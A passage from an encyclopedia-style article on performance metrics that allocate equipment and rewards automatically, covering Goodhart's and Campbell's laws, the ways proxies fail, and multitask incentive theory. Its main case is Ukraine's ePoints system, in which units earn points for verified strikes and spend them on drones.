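# Performance metrics that allocate equipment and rewards automatically in armies and public bodies, and how they are overseen

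## What metric-driven allocation is

In metric-driven allocation, an organisation scores reported results and distributes equipment, money or other rewards wholly or largely according to those scores. The scores are based on a performance metric, a number meant to show how well a person or unit did its work. Most large organisations collect such numbers and then debate what they mean, but in metric-driven allocation most of the debate happens earlier, when somebody sets the value of each result. The rewards are then calculated from those values.

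The largest military case is Ukraine's ePoints system, in which army units earn points for verified battlefield results and spend them on drones in a state-run online marketplace. Public bodies have run comparable systems for longer. In the early 2000s the English health service gave hospital and ambulance trusts star ratings that depended heavily on waiting-time and response-time targets, with rewards for good ratings and sanctions for bad ones. Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for older people, pays private insurers more for members whose records show more illness, and pays bonuses for high ratings on quality. The school district of Houston, Texas, scored teachers with a statistical model of their pupils' test results and used the scores to help decide bonuses and dismissals. Some American police departments have sent patrols to places that software chose using past crime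 records. In Colombia the army rewarded units for reported combat kills, and soldiers murdered civilians and presented them as guerrillas killed in combat.

### The five parts

A metric-driven allocation system has five parts: a measure, a check on reported results, a points table, an allocation rule and a budget. The following invented example shows how they fit together.

Suppose an army has several mine-clearing companies, and its engineering command wants the roads to be safe for people and supply trucks. The command cannot observe safety directly, so it uses kilometres of road cleared as its measure. In March one company reports clearing three kilometres.

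The report goes to an inspector, who compares the company's video and detector logs with a map of earlier work. This step, called verification, checks that a reported result happened and that whoever claims it achieved it. The inspector accepts two kilometres and rejects the third, because a neighbouring company cleared that stretch in February.

The points table then sets how many points each kind of result earns. A kilometre of road earns 20 points and a kilometre of footpath earns 5, so the two accepted kilometres of road earn 40. The company's other verified work brings its total for the month to 400. The ratio of 20 to 5 is somebody's opinion about how much a road matters compared with a path, and can't be derived from data on kilometres.

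The allocation rule turns points into shares. In this army each company receives

budget × (the company's points ÷ all companies' points).

All the companies together have earned 5,000 points, so this one is due 8% of the month's budget. That budget is 2 million euros, so its share is 160,000 euros' worth of equipment.

The calculation is simple, but the value of a point depends on the output of every company. A point is worth 400 euros in March. If every company doubled its output in April, the fund would stay the same size and a point would be worth 200 euros. A rule that fixed the value at 400 euros would protect the companies from this drop but put the budget at risk. The inspector's decisions also affect what every company receives. If the inspector had accepted the third kilometre, the company would have gained about 7,300 euros, all of it from other companies' shares.

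Two other features of the example recur in real systems. The first is unmeasured tasks, which are necessary but earn no points. Here they include marking minefields, repairing detectors and training recruits, and a company that does them conscientiously falls behind one that does not. The second is a feedback loop. Whatever the company buys with its 160,000 euros will help it clear more road in April, which raises its next score and its next share. The command may want this if the company is good, but if the company merely had an easy stretch of road in March, the loop will keep rewarding that luck.

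### Degrees of automation

Software can automate this work to different degrees. The simplest systems store the reports and add up the totals, and officers still decide the shares, using the totals for reference. A more automated system calculates each company's share, and an authorised person approves, changes or refuses it. In the most automated systems, the score triggers the allocation. Points are added to the company's account, and the company uses them to order equipment without anyone having to approve the individual order.

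Requiring an officer to approve each calculated share can produce much the same allocation as letting the score trigger it automatically. An officer who has one afternoon to approve 300 proposed shares, has no other information about the companies and must justify every departure from the software's figure will probably approve nearly all of them.

A system can also be automatic in one part and manual in another, so whether it is automated is a question to ask of each part separately. The engineering command could have people watch every video and let software do the rest. The software might then apply a bad rule to accurate scores for months before anyone checked. Or the command could use image-recognition software to check the videos and have a general set the shares by hand, in which case a sensible general might be working from wrong scores.

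Metric-driven allocation does not need machine learning. The rule in the example is one line of a spreadsheet. In theory, even a simple rule could go badly wrong. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), a mathematical study of optimising an approximate measure, suggests that the worst outcome it describes may arise with "essentially any algorithm" that changes the complex environment in which it operates.

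In metric-driven allocation, points entitle a unit to part of a budget, and under a proportional rule any gain for one unit leaves less for the others. Many firms also award points through gamification, which *Gamification of Enterprise Systems* (Schmidt-Kraepelin, Lins and colleagues, 2019) defines as the use of game design elements outside games. In the paper's example, users of a customer-records program collect a badge for 25 logins, reach the first level at 200 points and see their rank on a leaderboard. These rewards bring standing among colleagues rather than a share of a budget.

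### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Kilometres cleared is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the result actually wanted, which here is a road that people can use without being hurt. *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* similarly defines indicators as statistics that can serve as a proxy for things nobody can measure directly. Any proxy can be gamed, meaning that people can raise the score without improving the result it stands for. ISRF's *Target Culture and How To Defeat It* gives an example from English hospitals under a waiting-time target, where staff put trolleys in hallways and redesignated them as beds.

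The best-known statement of the problem comes from central banking. In the early 1970s central banks began trying to control inflation by steering the quantity of money. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to choose the measure that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In a first-person account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls that the oil shock and other disturbances of 1973–74 could explain some of this, but he was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures governments had picked as targets. Britain had changed its approach in 1971, and in *Problems of Monetary Management* Goodhart (1984) called what followed "troublesome and at times unhappy".

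In a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia lists the paper as the first reference to Goodhart's law. The version that most people quote is blunter and comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paper on British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

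Strathern's sentence is easier to remember, but it is stronger than Goodhart's claim. He wrote of a tendency, and he describes his original remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Designers of an allocation system need only the weaker claim that a measure becomes less reliable once people gain by raising it. How much less has to be judged from evidence in each case. Goodhart also notes, though the slogan omits this, that authorities that set a target often want to show that they met it, so they may overlook manipulation by the people they are supposed to control. In the mine-clearing army, the command that reports total kilometres to the defence ministry has its own reason not to send out too many inspectors.

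Campbell's law, named after the American social scientist Donald T. Campbell, may well be older than Goodhart's law. As Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) quote it in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The law therefore concerns both the number and the work it is meant to measure.

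Campbell's examples show why he distinguished corruption of a number from distortion of the activity it measures. He illustrated the first with Chicago, where people trusted the census and doubted the election results, although elaborate precautions surrounded the voting and hardly any surrounded the census. He thought this was because jobs, money and power depended on the votes, while until recently nobody had used the census figures for political decisions. Both effects appeared in Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, where a school programme paid outside contractors according to their pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught the answers to items on the test, so the scores became worthless as information and the children spent their lessons on the wrong thing. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

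### Four ways a proxy fails

Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a regulator who cannot see the true goal and so accepts whatever scores above some threshold on a proxy. They use "Goodhart effect" to mean that the statistical relationship between the goal and the proxy collapses when somebody optimises the proxy. They sort these failures into four kinds.

Regressional failure comes from noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone. Height is correlated with ability, but many of the tallest candidates will not be especially good players. In the simplest model, the proxy equals the goal plus random error, so selecting for a high proxy value also selects for high error. Suppose error varies as widely across companies as real performance does, the two are unrelated, and both follow a bell curve. Then if a company scores 100 points above average, the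 best estimate of its real performance is only 50 points above average.

Manheim and Garrabrant say this effect is unavoidable with an inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest kind to beat, since Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising an estimate on imperfect evidence, gives the right discount. These positions are compatible because the discount stops an organisation from expecting too much of its top scorers but cannot show which of them were lucky.

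The damage depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* finds that errors that follow a bell curve do only slight harm. When huge errors are much more common than huge achievements, a higher score among the top scores can go with a worse result. This finding comes from a simple model, and few organisations know how their own errors are distributed. It still suggests checking the largest claims first, because one clerk who types 30 kilometres instead of 3 can do more harm than a dozen small exaggerations.

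Extremal failure happens when pursuing high scores leads outside the range in which the proxy was useful. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can withstand. Within the gauge's range, the reading is a fair guide to the expected damage, but above that range the relationship no longer holds. Similarly, a mine-clearing company that clears one kilometre of road a day may leave the road safe. If the reward pushes it to clear four, the command has no evidence about how many mines a company misses at that speed. *Embedded Agency* considers extremal failure harder to anticipate than regressional failure, because the change can be sharp and ordinary cases give no warning of it.

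In causal failure, the intervention itself breaks the link between proxy and goal. A developer may correctly read an accurate map of strong winds, then build so many windmills there that they slow the wind and make the map wrong. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes a more common form, in which proxy and goal are correlated but neither causes the other, so changing one may not change the other. If a command noticed that its best companies filed the longest reports and began to give points for length, it would get longer reports but not necessarily better companies.

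Adversarial failure requires a second party with its own aims. In the standard story, which Manheim and Garrabrant tell with some doubt about its truth, British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, people bred cobras to kill for the reward, and India ended up with more cobras than before. The scheme had a measure and a reward, but its check was incomplete because a dead cobra was no proof that the snake had ever been wild.

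Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish people who exploit a metric they know the regulator will use from people whose aims the regulator has changed with an incentive. Metric-driven allocation belongs with the incentives, since its rewards are usually meant to change what units try to do. This design leaves it open to the adversarial kind of failure, but gaming is not inevitable and depends largely on whether faking a result is easier than producing one. The four kinds often occur together, and a remedy for one may not help with another. For example, discounting for noise would not have stopped the cobra breeders, and honest reporting does not make a wind gauge accurate in a hurricane.

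### Why organisations adopt such systems, and why critics distrust them

Organisations still adopt these systems for legitimate reasons, one of which is speed. In a large organisation, a request for equipment passes through several offices while the unit waits. With a points table and an allocation rule, the unit can become entitled to equipment as soon as its result is verified.

Another reason to allocate by formula is to limit favouritism. Education Next's *The School Inspector Calls*, on school inspection in England, notes that evaluators who use their own judgement may capture what matters, but that favouritism can corrupt this judgement when no formal rule binds them. A company commander who has quarrelled with headquarters therefore has good reason to prefer a formula.

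A third attraction is local choice. A unit knows better than a distant office whether it is short of detectors or batteries, and it can spend its points accordingly. This benefit comes from the freedom to spend, so the army could also get it without scoring, by giving every company the same sum.

Metric-driven allocation can also improve information. Units rewarded for reporting will report promptly and attach evidence, so a headquarters that used to wait weeks for incomplete reports may get a current picture of the whole front. Campbell's law threatens this benefit more directly than the others, because the reward also gives units a reason to exaggerate their reports. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, accepts that metrics are useful for both measuring and motivating, and attributes the harm to naive use, which can distort a system until it undermines the original goal.

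Better statistics would not answer some of the critics' objections. Strathern complained that audit in universities "has a life of its own that jeopardizes the life it audits", as its procedures spread and people reorganise their work around them. Schmidt-Kraepelin and colleagues report a similar worry that points and other game elements in workplace software may come to matter more than the software's core function. Favouritism may also survive in the table that sets the value of each task. Whoever decided that a road is worth four times as much as a footpath favoured the companies that work on roads. That single decision applies to every company, and a company commander may have no way to contest it.

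## How Ukraine's points-for-equipment system works

Ukraine launched the ePoints system, officially called Army of Drones Bonus, in August 2024. It has the same parts as the invented mine-clearing army's system, but it mostly rewards strikes on Russian soldiers, vehicles and drones.

The State Special Communications Service, a government agency, ran part of the first version. Accounts differ on what units then received for their points. Forbes Ukraine's *Програма розподілу дронів між підрозділами «е-Бали» отримає додатково понад 2 млрд грн* says units exchanged points for drones of their choice. The BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* reports that units could turn points into cash, which many combined with crowdfunded money to buy extra equipment. On 1 July 2025 the agency handed its role to the Defence Procurement Agency, two ministries and Brave1, a state technology cluster of government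 and military specialists. Units began ordering under the new model that August, so some Ukrainian reports date the whole programme from then.

### One strike, from video to delivery

Suppose a Ukrainian drone crew hits a Russian howitzer with an explosive drone while another drone films from above. The crew's unit uploads the video and any photographs to DELTA, the military's digital battlefield system, as a claim that is not yet verified.

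The claim goes to analysts at an undisclosed office in Kyiv. They watch the footage, decide whether the strike happened and which unit deserves the credit, and classify the result as "hit" or "destroyed", which earn different numbers of points. One analyst told the BBC that artillery is the hardest part of the work because Russian crews hide and dig in so well. His team analyses thousands of hits a day. Some claims overlap, and a soldier complained to the BBC that units spend too much time trying to claim each other's hits.

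Once an analyst confirms the strike, the unit receives the table's points for a howitzer. A unit member authorised to buy equipment then logs in through DELTA to Brave1 Market, the state's online marketplace, which displays the unit's balance. The buyer can choose drones, ground robots and electronic warfare equipment, which jams or disrupts enemy signals. Most products must be codified, meaning that the Ministry of Defence has registered the model for military supply. dev.ua's *e-points 2.0* lists one exception, Ukrainian-made FPV drones, which are small, usually explosive, and steered by a pilot through a live video feed. The marketplace marks the products that units can buy with points. Their manufacturers have passed the Defence Procurement Agency's checks and signed preliminary framework agreements with it, so the buyer does not have to vet them.

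The buyer confirms the order and names the local district where the unit wants the goods. The unit and the manufacturer agree on the exact delivery point directly. The order then passes automatically to DOT-Chain Defence, the digital system where the procurement agency manages contracts, deliveries and paperwork. The agency concludes the contract, and the unit can track the order on screen.

The unit does not pay for the drones. When they arrive, it signs a digital delivery note with the supplier. The supplier later issues an acceptance certificate for everything it delivered over a set period. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *How the military can obtain equipment through DOT-Chain Defence*, the supplier, the unit's commander and the procurement agency must all sign the certificate before the supplier can be paid.

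People therefore film and submit videos, verify claims, choose equipment and sign documents. Software transmits the claims, shows the unit's balance, forwards its orders and produces the documents. The ministry's procedure does not require a higher headquarters to approve individual purchases. Once an analyst has accepted a claim, the unit can spend the points on anything in the catalogue, which places ePoints near the automatic end of the range. Most of the human judgement goes into setting the values in the points table and assessing the videos. If an analyst mistakes a damaged tank for a destroyed one, the unit receives 40 points instead of 20, and no later step in the ministry's procedure reviews that decision.

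According to the ministry's guide, the Ministry of Digital Transformation and Brave1 are responsible for everything up to the order, and the procurement agency is responsible for the rest. Brave1 also took over verification in 2025, so the same organisation checks the claims that earn points and runs the marketplace where units spend them.

### The legal basis

The programme's current model is based on a resolution that Ukraine's government, the Cabinet of Ministers, adopted in 2025. According to dev.ua, the resolution introduced a system for accumulating points for verified destruction of enemy targets and widened the range of equipment that units could buy. From August 2025, units could spend the points they had earned in June, along with any left over from earlier.

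The government has also changed what earns points. It decided to reward supply runs by ground robots, according to dev.ua's *The government has expanded the "Drone Army.Bonus" program*. Until then, units had earned points for using drones and artillery and for laying mines. In December 2026 the government amended the resolution again to reward shooting down jet-powered drones, according to a ministry statement reported in Novynarnia's *За збиття реактивних дронів військовим нараховуватимуть уп'ятеро більше бойових балів* (2026).

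It is less clear how much the Ministry of Defence can change on its own. Its announcement of a large expansion in March 2026, *Updated e-Points system*, presents the changes as the ministry's work and mentions no Cabinet decision. The short press release may have left one out, or the resolution may let the ministry set some values itself. A unit that considers a value unfair needs to know who can change it.

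A separate Cabinet resolution, number 1275, governs the central purchase of drones. StateWatch's *Порівняльний аналіз порядку закупівлі безпілотних систем* (2026), a comparison of Ukrainian drone-buying procedures, describes the process for the armed forces. By the end of the third quarter of each year, the logistics directorate of the General Staff works out what the forces need, and the chief of the General Staff approves these needs for three years. Staff officers then draw up a list that fits the needs to the available money and has two levels of priority. A deputy defence minister approves the list, and the Defence Procurement Agency buys from it. Under ePoints, by contrast, a unit can place an order whenever it has enough points.

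The Cabinet also moved more than UAH 2 billion (about $47 million) into the programme on 22 September 2025, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Government allocates over UAH 2 billion to Ministry of Defence*. The money came from the income tax on the pay of soldiers and police officers, which Ukrainians call the military tax, and was part of the Ministry for Strategic Industries' share that it had not spent.

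### How the points table has changed

Officials have revised the table repeatedly as the fighting changed. The dates below show when officials or journalists reported each value or change, so a value may have taken effect earlier than the date listed.

| Date | Value or change |
|---|---|
| Before mid-2025 | 2 points for killing a soldier, later 6 |
| By mid-2025 | 40 points for destroying a tank and 20 for damaging one; up to 50 for a multiple rocket launcher; ten times as much for capturing a soldier as for killing one |
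| September 2025 | Points for soldiers double, from 6 to 12 |
| Autumn 2025 | Supply runs by ground robots begin to earn points |
| December 2025 | Evacuations by ground robot begin to earn points |
| March 2026 | Snipers, mobile fire groups and army aviation join the table; new uses of unmanned systems earn a multiplier |
| April 2026 | A Russian drone operator earns twice as much as an infantryman |
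| 4 December 2026 | A jet-powered Geran drone earns five times as much as a piston-engine Shahed |

The points awarded for hitting a Russian soldier have risen sixfold, from 2 to 6 and then to 12 in September 2025. Brave1 told the BBC that the first increase reflected Russia's growing use of small groups that advance on foot or by motorcycle. Those groups gave Ukrainian crews fewer armoured vehicles and more individual soldiers to hit. Digital State UA's *Drone Bonus Program* gives much the same reason for the second increase.

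The figure of 12 comes from Andriy Hrytseniuk, Brave1's director, as reported in Petrov's *Brave1 details evolving “ePoints” systems for decentralised procurement*, an article for the defence publisher Janes. He still put a destroyed tank at 40 points. Raising the reward for killing a soldier from 6 points to 12 therefore cut the number of kills worth as much as one tank from about seven to between three and four. This gave drone crews that could pursue either target much more reason to go after soldiers.

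If the tenfold multiplier still applies, capturing a prisoner now earns 120 points, as much as destroying three tanks. According to the BBC, prisoners earn more because Ukraine can exchange them with Russia. The higher reward also gives units a reason to spare soldiers who are hors de combat because they have surrendered, though it does not settle whether a state may reward killing at all. It is unclear when the multiplier was introduced, because an analyst described it to the BBC in mid-2025 but Digital State UA presented it as new that autumn.

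Russian drone operators have become a priority because killing one may prevent many later attacks. UNN's *Ministry of Defense doubles "bonuses" for destroying enemy drone operators* reports that the ministry aims to hit operators before they can use their drones. If killing an infantryman still earns 12 points, killing an operator earns 24.

Other changes extended the table beyond strikes. The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in UNN's *В Україні оновили систему єБалів* that the programme started with drone hits and later added reconnaissance and ground-robot missions. Units now earn points for some tasks that weren't measured before, such as using a robot to carry ammunition forward or bring back a wounded soldier, so that nobody has to make the trip on foot. The March 2026 expansion added snipers, helicopters and other army aircraft, and mobile fire groups, which defend against drones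 with weapons such as machine guns.

The innovation multiplier of March 2026 gives a unit extra points for using unmanned systems in a new way. The ministry hopes this will help it find good tactics early and spread them. Somebody must decide what counts as new, which is harder to judge from a video than whether a gun has exploded. In January 2026 the ministry also planned to make points depend on how far away a unit struck, according to hi-tech.ua's *Е-бали зможуть отримувати авіація, ППО та снайпери* (2026), because it wanted to cut Russian supply lines and reach drone crews behind the front.

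Under the December 2026 change, hitting a Geran-4 or Geran-5 with short-range air defence earns five times as many points as hitting an ordinary Shahed, according to the ministry's statement. The two Geran models are jet-powered relatives of the Shahed, the slower long-range attack drone that Russia launches at Ukraine. At first Ukraine could bring the jet versions down effectively only with aircraft. Fast interceptor drones and automatic gun turrets can now do it too, and the ministry wants units to use them more. Interfax-Ukraine opened its report by writing that the jets would earn five times as many points "as before", but the ministry's statement, quoted later in the same report, compares them with Shaheds. None of these announcements gives the points for a Shahed, so the new value is known only as a multiple.

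Sources disagree on some other values. Hrytseniuk gives 12 points for a "casualty", a word that normally covers both the dead and the wounded, and Digital State UA writes that the September 2025 doubling applied to killing or injuring. But the BBC's analyst said that hits and kills earn different amounts, and UNITED24 Media gave the earlier 6 points specifically for "eliminating" a soldier. Wounding a soldier may therefore earn the same number of points as killing one, or fewer. Some accounts give 8 points for a tank, but Brave1's statement to the BBC and Hrytseniuk's later account both give 40. The Washington Post describes the values as classified. Officials still give examples to journalists, so outsiders can piece together some values and ratios but cannot check the whole table.

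Ukraine's military ombudsman has proposed a scheme in which soldiers would earn points for time served and qualify for discharge at 12 points. Focus' *Уп'ятеро більше мотивації* calls this scheme "ePoints" too, but it is unrelated to the points-for-equipment system.

### How much units have ordered

Orders under the new model passed UAH 1 billion within a month. By 25 August, units had ordered 22,000 drones and electronic warfare systems, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Military units have ordered drones worth over UAH 1 billion* (2025). The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market* put the total at UAH 33 billion by June 2026. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* reports an official dollar figure from August 2026. The table converts the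 hryvnia sums at 44 hryvnias to the dollar.

| Date | Orders since August 2025 | In dollars | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late August 2025 | Over UAH 1 billion | $23 million | Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine |
| Mid-October 2025 | Over UAH 4 billion | $91 million | Digital State UA |
| Early December 2025 | UAH 8.5 billion | $193 million | UNN |
| March 2026 | Over UAH 20 billion | $455 million | Ministry of Defence of Ukraine |
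| June 2026 | Over UAH 33 billion | $750 million | Ministry of Defence of Ukraine |
| 5 August 2026 | About UAH 44 billion | $1 billion | Kyiv Independent |

Currency conversions in press reports need checking. One April 2026 report converted UAH 14 billion to $319,000 instead of about $319 million.

Participation grew more slowly than spending. Forbes Ukraine counted over 300 participating units in September 2025, and the ministry counted over 400 in June 2026. Fedorov told the BBC in mid-2025 that 90–95% of fighting units were taking part. Most of the later growth in orders must therefore have come from units ordering more equipment, or more expensive equipment, rather than from new units joining.

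Officials give an average delivery time of 10 days, and the Defence Procurement Agency's *UAH 266 Million Worth of Equipment Delivered Through the Army of Drones* (2025) reported one shipment of FPV drones that took five. The totals suggest that many orders take longer. In January 2026, Novyny Donbasu's *Через Brave1 Market військові замовили 240 тисяч дронів* reported official figures of about 240,000 drones ordered in half a year and just over 160,000 drones and other items delivered, which leaves around 80,000 outstanding. If deliveries took ten days on average, only about 13,000 drones would be outstanding at a steady pace of ordering, or about 40,000 if units were ordering three times as fast by January. The official average may count only completed deliveries and so leave out orders that units are still waiting for.

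The programme supplements central supply, according to the ministry's guide. StateWatch puts the 2025 drone budgets of the main state buyers at UAH 178 billion, of which the Defence Procurement Agency had 128 billion. In less than a year, units used points to order UAH 33 billion of equipment, a little under a fifth of the UAH 178 billion. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and points also buy ground robots and jammers. The sums may also overlap, because the agency pays for both central purchases and orders made with points.

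Units can also spend their own budgets on Brave1 Market, where, according to UNITED24 Media, they may contact manufacturers directly. dev.ua's *The Ministry of Defense is implementing a guaranteed monthly supply of drones* reports that the ministry has also announced a basic monthly minimum of drones for brigades, so a brigade that scores poorly one month still receives drones the next. How much this protects a brigade depends on how the minimum compares with the number of drones it uses.

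### Published rankings

The Ministry of Defence publishes rankings of units by the points they have earned. Points were unevenly distributed in one May, according to Hrytseniuk's figures. Of the 914,101 points earned that month, the special operations centre of the Security Service of Ukraine earned 101,074 (11%) and a drone brigade known as Madyar's Birds earned 66,718 (7%). If 400 units had shared the points equally, each would have received 0.25%.

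Some of this gap reflects skill, but size and assignment matter too. In hi-tech.ua's list of the top ten units for 2025, seven have unmanned systems in their names. A specialist drone brigade exists to produce the results that the table has rewarded since the start, while an infantry brigade must also hold ground. According to Petrov, Brave1 studies the high scorers for methods that others could copy, and weak scorers can be singled out for improvement. A low rank may mean that a unit needs training, or only that it has a different job.

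Petrov notes that Hrytseniuk gave no prices in points, but the value of a point can be roughly estimated. Units earned 12 points per casualty only from September 2025, so his May figures probably date from 2026. Orders rose by about UAH 13 billion between March and June that year, or some 4.3 billion a month. Dividing that by the points earned in May gives around UAH 4,700 per point, a little over $100. At that rate, a unit would receive about $1,300 worth of equipment for a casualty and about $4,300 for a destroyed tank. Units can save points from one month to the next, so the real value could be well above or below this.

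### What the ministry does with the data

From the start, officials wanted the scheme to provide information as well as motivation. Fedorov told the BBC that it was "first and foremost" about "quality data, the mathematics of war", and that when officials change the values "we can see how motivation changes". In January 2026 he reported that drones had hit about 820,000 Russian targets during 2025, including 240,000 soldiers killed or seriously wounded, 29,000 pieces of heavy equipment and 32,000 strike or reconnaissance drones. These totals don't show whether the points caused any of the hits, since Ukraine would have flown many of the same missions without them.

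The ministry has given manufacturers online accounts that show in real time how their products perform in combat, according to Novyny Donbasu. A drone maker no longer has to rely on calls from units to learn that a model often misses.

The data also influence what the state buys centrally. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence changes approach to drone procurement* describes an order that Fedorov signed after he moved from the digital ministry to the defence ministry. Units make requests, and the General Staff turns them into a list of technical specifications without brand names. A rating of drone models then determines which products the state should buy to meet those specifications. The rating combines combat results from ePoints, purchasing records from Brave1 Market and DOT-Chain Defence, and mission data from DELTA and a newer system called Mission Control. The order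 reserves 80% of the money for products that the data show to be effective, and the other 20% for new developments that need testing in combat.

In its June 2026 account of orders on Brave1 Market, the ministry repeats that these data are the basis for central requirements. This confirms the policy, but neither announcement shows how many contracts were awarded because of the rating. The ministry also claims that the method eliminates human intervention, which is overstated even by its own description. Officers still write the specifications, and somebody has to decide how much a confirmed strike counts in the rating compared with a purchase.

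Units have no reason to submit videos of misses, because misses earn nothing. This gap in the combat data matters more for procurement than for rewards. A drone model with 50 confirmed strikes is excellent if units launched 60 and poor if they launched 500. Purchasing records help a little, since they show roughly how many drones units had. Mission Control could help more. According to UNN's *Mission Control for drone management in DELTA is being launched*, it is meant to bring all drone operations into one system and collect their data automatically. If units log every flight there, the ministry can compare strikes with launches.

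Verified footage with a label for each target could also be used to train image-recognition software. The ministry's announcements about ePoints and procurement describe analysis and purchasing but do not mention training AI models.

Using the same data for rewards and for central purchases creates a second feedback loop. Units that spend their points on a popular drone will fly it more and submit more strikes with it, which raises its rating and leads the state to buy more of them. The ministry wants this if the drone is good, but a better model from a small manufacturer may have too few flights to earn a rating and must then compete with every other newcomer for the 20%.

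## Choosing what to measure and what each result is worth

A drone crew can spend an afternoon attacking Russian infantry or watching over its own side's supply road. If only the strikes earn points, the crew has a reason to neglect the road. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gave economists their standard account of this problem. When a person has several tasks, a reward affects how they divide their attention as well as how hard they work, so rewarding one task can draw effort away from the others.

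Their main example is the dispute over paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking, speaking and writing, and more on the basic skills tested. Earlier economic models gave the worker only one task, so they could not represent this shift in effort.

### A hundred sorties

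Suppose a drone unit can fly 100 sorties a week. A strike sortie earns 4 points on average, including misses, and a sortie that protects the supply route earns nothing. The brigade needs both, because strikes soon stop if no batteries or explosives arrive, and an open road is little use once Russian infantry has overrun the position it supplies. A crude model of the value to the brigade is the number of strike sorties multiplied by the number of protection sorties.

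| Strike sorties | Protection sorties | Points earned | Value to the brigade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 200 | 2,500 |
| 80 | 20 | 320 | 1,600 |
| 100 | 0 | 400 | 0 |

When the unit moves from an even split to an 80-20 split in favor of strikes, its score rises by 60% and its value to the brigade falls by 36%. Every strike in the higher score is real, so an honest analyst would confirm them all. Lowering the reward to 1 point per sortie would not stop a unit that cared only about its score from making this change, because each sortie moved from the road to strikes would still add a point.

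Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a general version of this. If a worker can shift effort freely between two tasks, and the result is worthless without the one that nobody can measure, the best reward for the measured task is zero. In their example, a homeowner can easily check whether a builder finishes a renovation on time but can't easily measure care or helpful advice, so a fixed fee may serve the owner better than a bonus for punctuality.

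This result assumes that people do some work without a bonus and, up to a point, don't mind how they divide it, so a commander can simply tell them what to do. The assumption is plausible for soldiers, whose lives may depend on the road. But soldiers who care about the road are unlikely to abandon it for a few points, so in practice a small reward would probably move only some sorties.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a formula for cases where effort moves more gradually. In simplified notation it is

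best reward = (B₁ − d × B₂) ÷ (1 + N).

Here B₁ is the value of one more strike sortie, B₂ is the value of one more protection sortie, and d is the number of protection sorties lost for each extra strike sortie. N grows when the score is noisier, when the people being paid dislike risk more, and when the burden of extra effort rises faster.

If a strike sortie is worth 3 and a protection sortie 5, and flying five more strikes means only one fewer sortie protecting the road, d is 0.2 and the top of the formula is 2. Some reward for strikes then makes sense. If each extra strike sortie replaces a protection sortie, d is 1 and the top is −2, so the command would do better to discourage strikes. If crews can watch the road on the way to their targets, flying more strikes makes protection easier, so d is negative and the formula can give a stronger reward.

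A command that cannot measure protection can assign it separately from strikes instead of weakening the reward for strikes. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, and offer strong rewards only in the first job. A crew that only flies strikes would then have no road-guarding duties to neglect. Under ePoints, however, the points belong to the unit, so a commander in charge of both crews could still gain by moving pilots and drones to the strike crew. The two tasks would have to go to different units, and those guarding roads would need a source of drones other than ePoints.

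The command can also order the unit to fly at least 50 protection sorties. Holmstrom and Milgrom treat such constraints as substitutes for rewards, useful when performance is hard to assess. Counting sorties is easier than judging how safe a road is, but a crew can fly 50 sorties carelessly.

The choice of commander also affects how strongly a result can safely be rewarded. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (2026), a theoretical paper about companies that pursue both profit and social impact, finds that appointing a manager biased towards the harder-to-measure goal can be best. The company can then reward profit strongly, because the manager's own preference for social impact offsets that incentive. By the same logic, a brigade could more safely reward strikes if its commander was known to be stubborn about supply routes.

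Much of the evidence for the multitask theory is indirect. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains, where franchise owners kept at least 90% of their sales revenue while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. This fits the theory because owners have their own reason to look after a restaurant's long-term value, and managers on a large sales bonus might not. But the comparison does not show that anyone moved effort from one task to another.

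Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, describes how the American retailer Sears paid its car-repair mechanics according to the profit on repairs that customers approved. Sears abolished the plan in 1992 after mechanics misled customers into unnecessary work. Gibbons also reports that output rose when a company that fitted car windscreens replaced salaries with a payment per windscreen, but he adds that few jobs are as narrow or as easy to monitor. A single drone strike is similarly narrow and easy to monitor, unlike the work of a whole brigade.

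### How strong the reward should be

Economists have also asked how strong a reward should be when the score only partly matches the intended result. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by how much it distorts effort and how much risk it puts on the person being paid. Gibbons derives a short formula for the distortion. The formula is often associated with Baker, although Gibbons and Kaplan (2015), in *Formal Measures in Informal Management*, credit the basic model to Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie.

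Let a₁ be a unit's effort on strikes and a₂ its effort on protecting the road, and write the pair as a. The pair f gives the real value of one unit of effort on each task, and the pair g gives the points that it earns. Then:

- the value produced is f·a, which means f₁a₁ + f₂a₂;
- the score is g·a, which means g₁a₁ + g₂a₂;
- the cost of the effort is |a|²/2, which means (a₁² + a₂²)/2, so each extra bit of effort on a task costs more than the last;
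- the reward for each point is b.

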